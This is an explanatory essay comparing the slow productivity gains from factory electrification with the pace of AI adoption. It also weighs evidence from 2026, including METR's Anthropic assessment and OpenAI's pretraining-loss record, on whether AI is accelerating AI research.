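In the 1890s some factories switched to "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Managers could switch off a department that had no work. Factories with group drive typically burned 20 to 25% less coal, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the coal savings cut total costs by less than 1%.

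### A motor for every machine

The last step was "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether. It usually cost more to install than group drive, in which one motor served a group of machines. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works nevertheless said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

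Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could move heavy parts through the space where belts had been, and workers had better light and more control over the speed of their machines. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker was summarizing what manufacturers told engineering societies, and those with disappointing results may have been less likely to report them. But even a much smaller increase in output would have been worth far more than the savings on coal.

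To get the full benefit of electricity, a company needed a different building. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes single-storey factories with machines laid out in a line. Their walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support line shafts. Few owners would scrap a working plant to build one. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to work with built-in motors, and had made little progress by 1904. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses, and one shoe factory in Maine ran on electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

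The table shows how electric motors spread in American factories, calculated from horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Share of motor capacity running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
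| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Devine's shares are slightly lower, at 53% for 1919 and 78% for 1929. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many of these motors drove single machines. Devine infers from textbooks and engineers' debates that unit drive did not become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War.

### When productivity responded

Economists measure this kind of improvement by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause must have been something most factories shared.

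Some of the delay follows from arithmetic. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it is more than half adopted. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 20%, so the same inputs yield 25% more output. If a share s of production uses it, the average cost is 1 − 0.2s times the old level. If adoption follows a logistic curve, s rises fastest at 50%. Average cost continues to fall after that, which makes an equal saving a larger percentage of the remaining cost, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, when s is about 53%.

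Electricity was only one cause of the surge. A summary of David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, attributes about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors on the factory floor. David and Wright add that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more output from each worker. If the war had not cut off immigration, or if utilities had lowered their prices sooner, the delay might have been quite different. David warned against using the dynamo's timetable to predict the computer's, so it would be a mistake to treat 40 years as the normal time for a technology to raise productivity.

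### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish methods, such as a new way to train a model, from applications, the products that companies build with those methods. Adoption comes after that, as people start to use the products and organizations change their procedures to suit. Methods may improve quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because the later steps are slow.

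Safety is one reason adoption is slow. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* repeats the essay's example of software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to introduce new systems slowly.

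Many systems also have to learn from real use. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing itself, but self-driving cars have taken two decades because engineers had to put each version on the road to find out what it did wrong. Systems face a similar problem in workplaces, where much of what employees know about how their company operates isn't written down.

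The closest parallel with factories is that organizations have to change before they benefit much from the technology. A company may need new procedures and job descriptions, and sometimes the law has to change too. The essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

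### Reasons AI could spread faster

Electricity needed power stations and wires, whereas AI software reaches customers over the internet, on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that integrating AI into work takes time even when everyone has instant access. The history of factory electrification mostly supports them. By 1919 more than half of factory power was electric, but most of the productivity gain came later. However, expensive electricity was one cause of that delay, and price is less of an obstacle for AI.

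Second Thoughts suggests that a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to the job, which no motor could do, so that companies would not have to reorganize around it. This could make adoption much faster, though not necessarily more profitable. Factories that replaced the steam engine with a motor also avoided reorganizing, and they gained little.

New companies could also speed up adoption. Devine notes that utilities found it easier to sell electric drive to firms building new plants than to firms that already generated their own power. A start-up designed around AI has no old procedures to replace and might take business from established competitors, as Uber did from taxi companies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety concerns will, and should, still limit the pace.

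In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan that Asterisk magazine published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra challenged the argument about real use. She thinks skills learned where data is plentiful, such as in games and programming, may transfer to work where it is scarce. After 10 million practice runs on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of 10 million. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would be strong evidence against a speed limit, but said he had not seen it yet.

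Cotra also expects AI companies to use their best systems first on their own research. The rest of the economy might then change little until AI had become far more capable. Narayanan's estimate that adoption will take decades depends on the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, while Cotra worries about the first place where AI has drastic effects. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if he saw AI companies quickly hand broad authority to their own systems, including control over purchasing and large sums of money.

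### The evidence in 2026

Access to AI has spread far faster than access to electric power did. In late 1886, four years after Edison began selling electricity, 250 motors designed by the engineer Frank Sprague, ranging from 0.5 to 15 horsepower, were running in American cities. In September 2026, nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The comparison favors AI because a motor was a major expense, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

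User numbers also don't measure how much work people do with AI, and there are signs that each person is using it more. OpenAI's users grew by about half in the year to September 2026, from the 800 million that Tech.eu reported in October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that overall demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year. If so, most of that growth comes from heavier use by each customer, including software agents that work for long periods on one request.

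National productivity figures show no surge so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. That rate is also unremarkable by past standards, since David's figures for American labour productivity imply growth of about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972 and 0.8% a year between 1988 and 1996.

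This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it isn't strong evidence against Cotra, because AI companies employ too few people for changes inside them to show up in national figures. It also doesn't rule out a modest effect. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), expects AI to raise annual economic growth only from about 2% to 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. That half-point difference would be hard to see in one year's data, but after 30 years it would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be.

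Software development is a better test of use within firms, because AI is good at programming and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, say there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause massive layoffs once it reaches some level of ability. They compare knowledge work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up the middle layer, while the other two "resist automation".

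If writing code takes half of a project's time and the rest of the work stays the same, a perfect AI programmer can at most double the project's speed. But the rest of the work may change too. Someone who judged electric motors by the cost of coal would have predicted savings of less than 1% and missed the much larger gains from rearranging the factory. Companies may likewise reorganize software projects so that deciding and delivering take less time, for example by building several versions and keeping the one that customers prefer. The factory case suggests that such changes could be worth a lot but could take many years.

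Evidence from the AI companies is mixed. METR's assessment that AI has probably helped speed up progress at Anthropic fits Cotra's expectation, but Naam's figures suggest that employees at OpenAI and Google can rely on AI only for tasks that take minutes. Neither shows companies giving AI the broad authority that Narayanan said would be convincing.

Narayanan has since said, in his ICML keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework is correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. The obvious candidate is AI that improves itself by doing AI research, though he said he was not very worried about it.

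### When slow adoption can slow capability

Adoption can be slow even while a technology improves quickly. By 1904, most engineers expected unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, to take over for nearly all large machine tools, but it didn't become common until about 20 years later. David's account of factories is therefore compatible with METR's time horizons continuing to double.

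Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, called it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won people over to their thesis, which does not depend on how good any one model is. The abstract of Narayanan's May 2026 Stanford Digital Economy Lab talk, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously". Their 2025 essay does argue that AI's abilities have some limits, for example that it will not forecast elections much better than trained people can. But that argument rests on how unpredictable elections are, and the history of electricity gives it no support.

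Adoption can affect how fast a technology improves. David finds that the real price of electricity in the United States fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Steam turbines were replacing steam engines in power stations. Larger turbines produced cheaper electricity, but a utility needed many customers to make one worthwhile, so each group of new customers helped lower the price for the next.

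AI companies also depend on customers. Slow adoption would leave them less money for training compute and less of the experience that developers can't get in a laboratory. Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming without waiting for customers, but a model that treats patients or manages a company needs feedback from the real world, which may take months or years to arrive. Slow adoption would therefore hold back AI most in fields like medicine and management, and much less in programming, which is a large part of AI research.

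## AI that does AI research: whether older industries had an equivalent

The main objection to comparing AI with any older industry is that AI models can write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the methods that train their successors. In steel, aviation and solar power, people did the research, so its pace depended on how many researchers companies could hire. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

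That process is called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what the term requires. METR (2026), in a research note on its economics, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Others mean AI that improves itself without human help. By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and older industries had something like it too.

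### Steel and chips helped to make themselves

Steelmakers built their converters, cranes and rolling mills out of iron and steel, and steel rails carried their coal and ore. Cheaper steel therefore made steelworks cheaper, which made steel cheaper again. But this feedback faded quickly. Suppose steel accounts for a tenth of the cost of making steel, including the cost of the plant. If an invention cuts the cost by 10%, the cheaper steel saves about another 1%, the next round saves 0.1%, and the total comes to about 11%. The feedback makes each invention slightly more valuable, but someone still has to come up with the next one.

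Computers have helped improve chips more than steel helped improve steelmaking. Nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand, so engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one. Even with this feedback, progress didn't keep speeding up. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, and maintaining that steady pace required an 18-fold rise in research effort.

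So feedback by itself doesn't produce runaway growth. But in both examples the feedback helped human researchers without replacing them, so people who expect AI to be different don't find the examples convincing.

### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of 2008 blog posts that became a book. One chapter, "The Weak Inside View", covers their disagreement about when past growth is a guide. Yudkowsky argues that the outside view, which forecasts from past cases, works as long as the causes behind those cases stay the same. When the causes change, past cases can mislead, and a forecaster has to reason from how the new thing works. Yudkowsky calls this inside view "weak" because it can support a general prediction, such as that growth will speed up a lot, but not a precise date or rate.

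Hanson answered in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that the argument relied on general concepts, or abstractions, from the economics of growth and innovation, not on AI resembling a steam engine. Hanson thinks these concepts also apply to machine minds. In those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar events. Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of optimization, meaning how powerfully a system can search for designs that achieve its goals. "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky's reply, quotes Hanson's complaint that analogy and causal modelling are only two of many ways to reason with abstractions. Hanson commented on the post that everything is new at some point, and that people always make sense of it with concepts they formed on older things.

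Hanson's outside view can imply an enormous acceleration in growth if the reference class goes back far enough. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 250-fold the first time and 60-fold the second. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. However, two jumps are very little evidence, and the figures for prehistory are rough. Hanson and Yudkowsky differed mainly over whether a single AI project could race ahead of everyone else, which Yudkowsky thought likely and Hanson did not.

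Yudkowsky was right that a trend can break when its causes change, and machines replacing human researchers would be such a change. But Hanson's economic concepts can describe that change and give a condition under which it leads to runaway growth.

### An equation for feedback

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation like this:

g = a × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and g is the growth rate of A. R is research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much additional effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, doubling effort helps less because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how much harder progress gets as the technology improves.

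Suppose the technology does its own research, so that R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A gives

g = a × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the technology improves if λ is larger than β, but if λ is smaller, growth slows even though research effort keeps rising. The table shows how long successive doublings take if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ/β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
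|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2 years | 16 years | 512 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 1 year | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days |
| 5 | 1 year | 7 months | 6 weeks | 2.5 days |

With a ratio of 2, the doublings come so quickly that the equation reaches infinity after 3.4 years. No real technology can grow infinitely, so some factor the equation leaves out would have to stop the growth. A forecaster can use the equation to predict whether growth will accelerate, but not how far the acceleration will go.

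The result also depends on how one measures A. Research effort rises "in step" with the technology only if doubling A doubles the amount of research the technology can do. This is a big assumption for transistors, and it would be meaningless for an AI test score.

### Why chips did not run away

For chips, λ/β can be calculated from the growth rates of research effort (R) and transistor counts (A). Transistor counts grew at a steady rate, so the rise in effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty, which means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Transistor counts doubled every two years, which is growth of 0.35 a year on the logarithmic scale. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is growth of 0.067 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a λ/β of about 5.

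Bloom and colleagues also tried other counts of research effort, which give ratios from 2.5, for Intel alone, to about 7, all well above 1. Chips seem to have been unusual, because the same calculation for the whole American economy gives a ratio of about a third.

By this measure, chips were a strong candidate for runaway growth. If research effort had risen in step with transistor counts, each doubling would have taken little more than half as long as the one before. But transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while research effort rose only 18-fold. Most of that effort came from engineers, whom companies had to train and pay, so it did not double each time transistor counts did. The number of engineers grew by about 7% a year.

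Design software made each engineer more productive, so the true research effort probably grew faster than the spending figures suggest, and a ratio of 5 is too high. If better software added as much to the growth of effort as hiring did, effort grew about twice as fast as Bloom and colleagues measured, and the ratio falls to about 2.6. In that case, the feedback from chips to chip research was half as strong as it needed to be to sustain itself. It supplied only half of the growth in effort that the steady pace required, and without hiring to supply the rest, progress would have slowed.

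Chipmakers also needed factories that could make their improved designs, so a million extra designers working around the clock would still have had to wait for the next generation of equipment.

### Whether computing power limits AI research

AI research may escape the first of these limits. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers can handle, so its research workforce could grow far faster than 7% a year. Models are also getting better at the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce published results from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test 15 months later. Reproducing someone else's result is much easier than having a good idea, but researchers spend a lot of time on it.

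The second limit still applies in part. A better training method needs no new factory, but researchers have to test it by training models, which takes computing power and time. Sceptics expect such bottlenecks to absorb most of the gains. Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement" from AI. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries give scientists better tools. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet Chollet thinks progress has been roughly linear, partly because new bottlenecks keep appearing. The history of chips supports only part of his argument, because growing effort there produced steady exponential growth.

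How much the bottleneck matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input can't replace the other at all. Suppose a company's research labour increases a hundredfold while its computing power stays the same, and both were equally important to begin with.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
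|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.6 | about 35 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Their baseline model gives an elasticity of about 2.6, which means labour replaces computing power easily. Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the latest AI systems, and it gives an elasticity of about zero, which means labour can hardly replace computing power at all. Data from four companies over one decade can't show which model is right, particularly since no company's research labour suddenly multiplied during that time.

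Estimates of λ/β for AI software are equally uncertain. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a central value of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or 1.16 on the logarithmic scale. If research staff doubled every year, effort grew by 0.69 on the same scale and the ratio is 1.7, which implies runaway growth. But if progress depended on computing power for experiments, and this grew four- or fivefold a year like training compute, the ratio is only 0.7 to 0.8, too low for runaway growth.

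The threshold is also higher if AI can supply only the labour. With an elasticity of 1 and both inputs equally important, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 41%, so λ/β has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate without more computing power. Chips would have been well above that threshold, but most estimates for AI software are below it. However, AI companies are also buying more computing power every year, which makes an acceleration easier for as long as they can keep buying more.

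Naam's estimate that feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself describes AI's contribution so far, so it could be correct even if fully automated research would make the feedback self-sustaining. METR's note considers other possible bottlenecks, including data shortages and the possibility that new algorithms help only with some abilities. It doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It also describes the parameter estimates in the underlying paper as "very loose".

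### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Theory leaves the question open, so measurements of what AI companies are doing now are valuable. The most detailed come from METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

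METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts the results of many tests on one scale. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though the result depends on several choices.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
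| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its latest internal models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The figure is lower when it includes other developers, and METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or to 3.

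The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, but the evidence about the cause is harder to judge. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can see the test scores but have to take METR's word for much of the rest, including the 80% estimate, which nobody outside the two organizations can check. METR does have a good reputation for independence, and it disclosed what kind of evidence was missing.

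In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have been later than OpenAI to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because they were not yet good enough at research. The best models in the industry are also not improving about four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if AI were now adding a second doubling to the first.

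This fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's claim that AI explains most of the faster pace today, but that claim rests on redacted evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the published scores and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but a jump with a smaller acceleration would leave less for AI assistance to explain.

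Anthropic's statements don't settle the matter either. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, defined roughly as twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

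### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI did double the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double, because progress also comes from more training compute, and AI assistance speeds up mainly the algorithms.

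Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally (an elasticity of 1), speeding up algorithms threefold takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary speed-up in labour keeps rising, and Cotra's final guess is about 10 times. That means each researcher does ten days' work every day, which is worth more than a team ten times as large because extra people have to coordinate.

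Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure of 10. But such reports can be badly wrong. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed just as much. Cotra's figure also isn't independent evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because Cotra assumed that it did when calculating the figure.

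Anthropic's code output is another clue. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged 8 times as much code per day into its software as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have made researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding and all other work matter equally, and researchers divide their time as before, 8 times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, but AI models may well write longer programs than people do. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

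Even a true tenfold speed-up would not by itself prove that the feedback will last. Suppose AI suddenly makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and then gets no more helpful. If λ and β are both 1, the pace will fall as ideas get harder to find, to 1.5 times the old rate within six months and 1.2 times within a year. With the values of λ and β for chips, it would still be 2.3 times the old rate after a year. A doubled pace that holds for a year therefore suggests either that AI's help has kept growing or that AI research gets harder only slowly. Either would make a lasting loop more likely, provided that AI caused the acceleration.

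The next doubling would also be harder. On Cotra's assumptions, reaching four times the original pace would require algorithms to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as they did at first. That takes 30 to 49 times the original labour, about five times what the first doubling took, even before ideas get harder to find. AI assistance might supply that labour, since a model that becomes slightly more reliable can sometimes take over a whole job. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time, although Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

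### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that much of modern AI's ability comes from training a model to predict text, so better prediction is a good measure of underlying progress. Pachocki released the record in the hope that developers would agree on a shared measure for safety rules.

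The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on how well it predicts the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss, or log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what comes next. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to two options. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

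Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which gives the sevenfold acceleration. Under the usual scaling laws, one would instead expect the yearly falls to get smaller as the loss does, because each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by a similar percentage.

However, the break looks sharp partly because progress before it was slow. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, about as much as the first line falls over the whole period from 2022 to early 2026, so OpenAI's base models can't have improved much in the nearly three years after GPT-4. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then released a model around March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as combining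 two years of research. OpenAI also had a lot of computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. On this account, it was catching up on work that people had already done.

More training compute could plausibly produce a sevenfold acceleration in the fall of the loss without any help from AI systems doing research. Under a 2020 scaling law, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much training compute. Compute for leading models grew four- or fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold over three years, so returning to that trend would have been more than enough. This is only a rough check, because the scaling law came from ordinary text and may not hold for OpenAI's code.

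Pachocki's own forecast also suggests that AI was not the main cause of the faster fall in loss. OpenAI's post says that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one it has brought in mathematics, as soon as 2027. If so, those advances had not yet started when the loss began to fall faster. AI could still have contributed by writing code and running experiments.

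Two indices of what finished AI models can do stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as the step-by-step working they write before answering. An older base model might then make up for its worse predictions by reasoning at length. If this hypothesis is right, a sevenfold acceleration in loss means much less than a sevenfold acceleration in ability.

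Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by releasing Anthropic's loss curve as well. Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But tracking loss can miss a large part of any recursive self-improvement, since AI could be speeding up reinforcement learning research while the loss stays on trend.

The next year of data should help distinguish catching up from a lasting change. If gw is right, the loss should soon go back to falling slowly, because a company can catch up only once. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, that would take about five months at the recent pace and about three years at the old one. If the loss keeps falling quickly, outsiders will also need to know how much computing power went into each model, because OpenAI could get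 the same result from much larger training runs as from better ideas.
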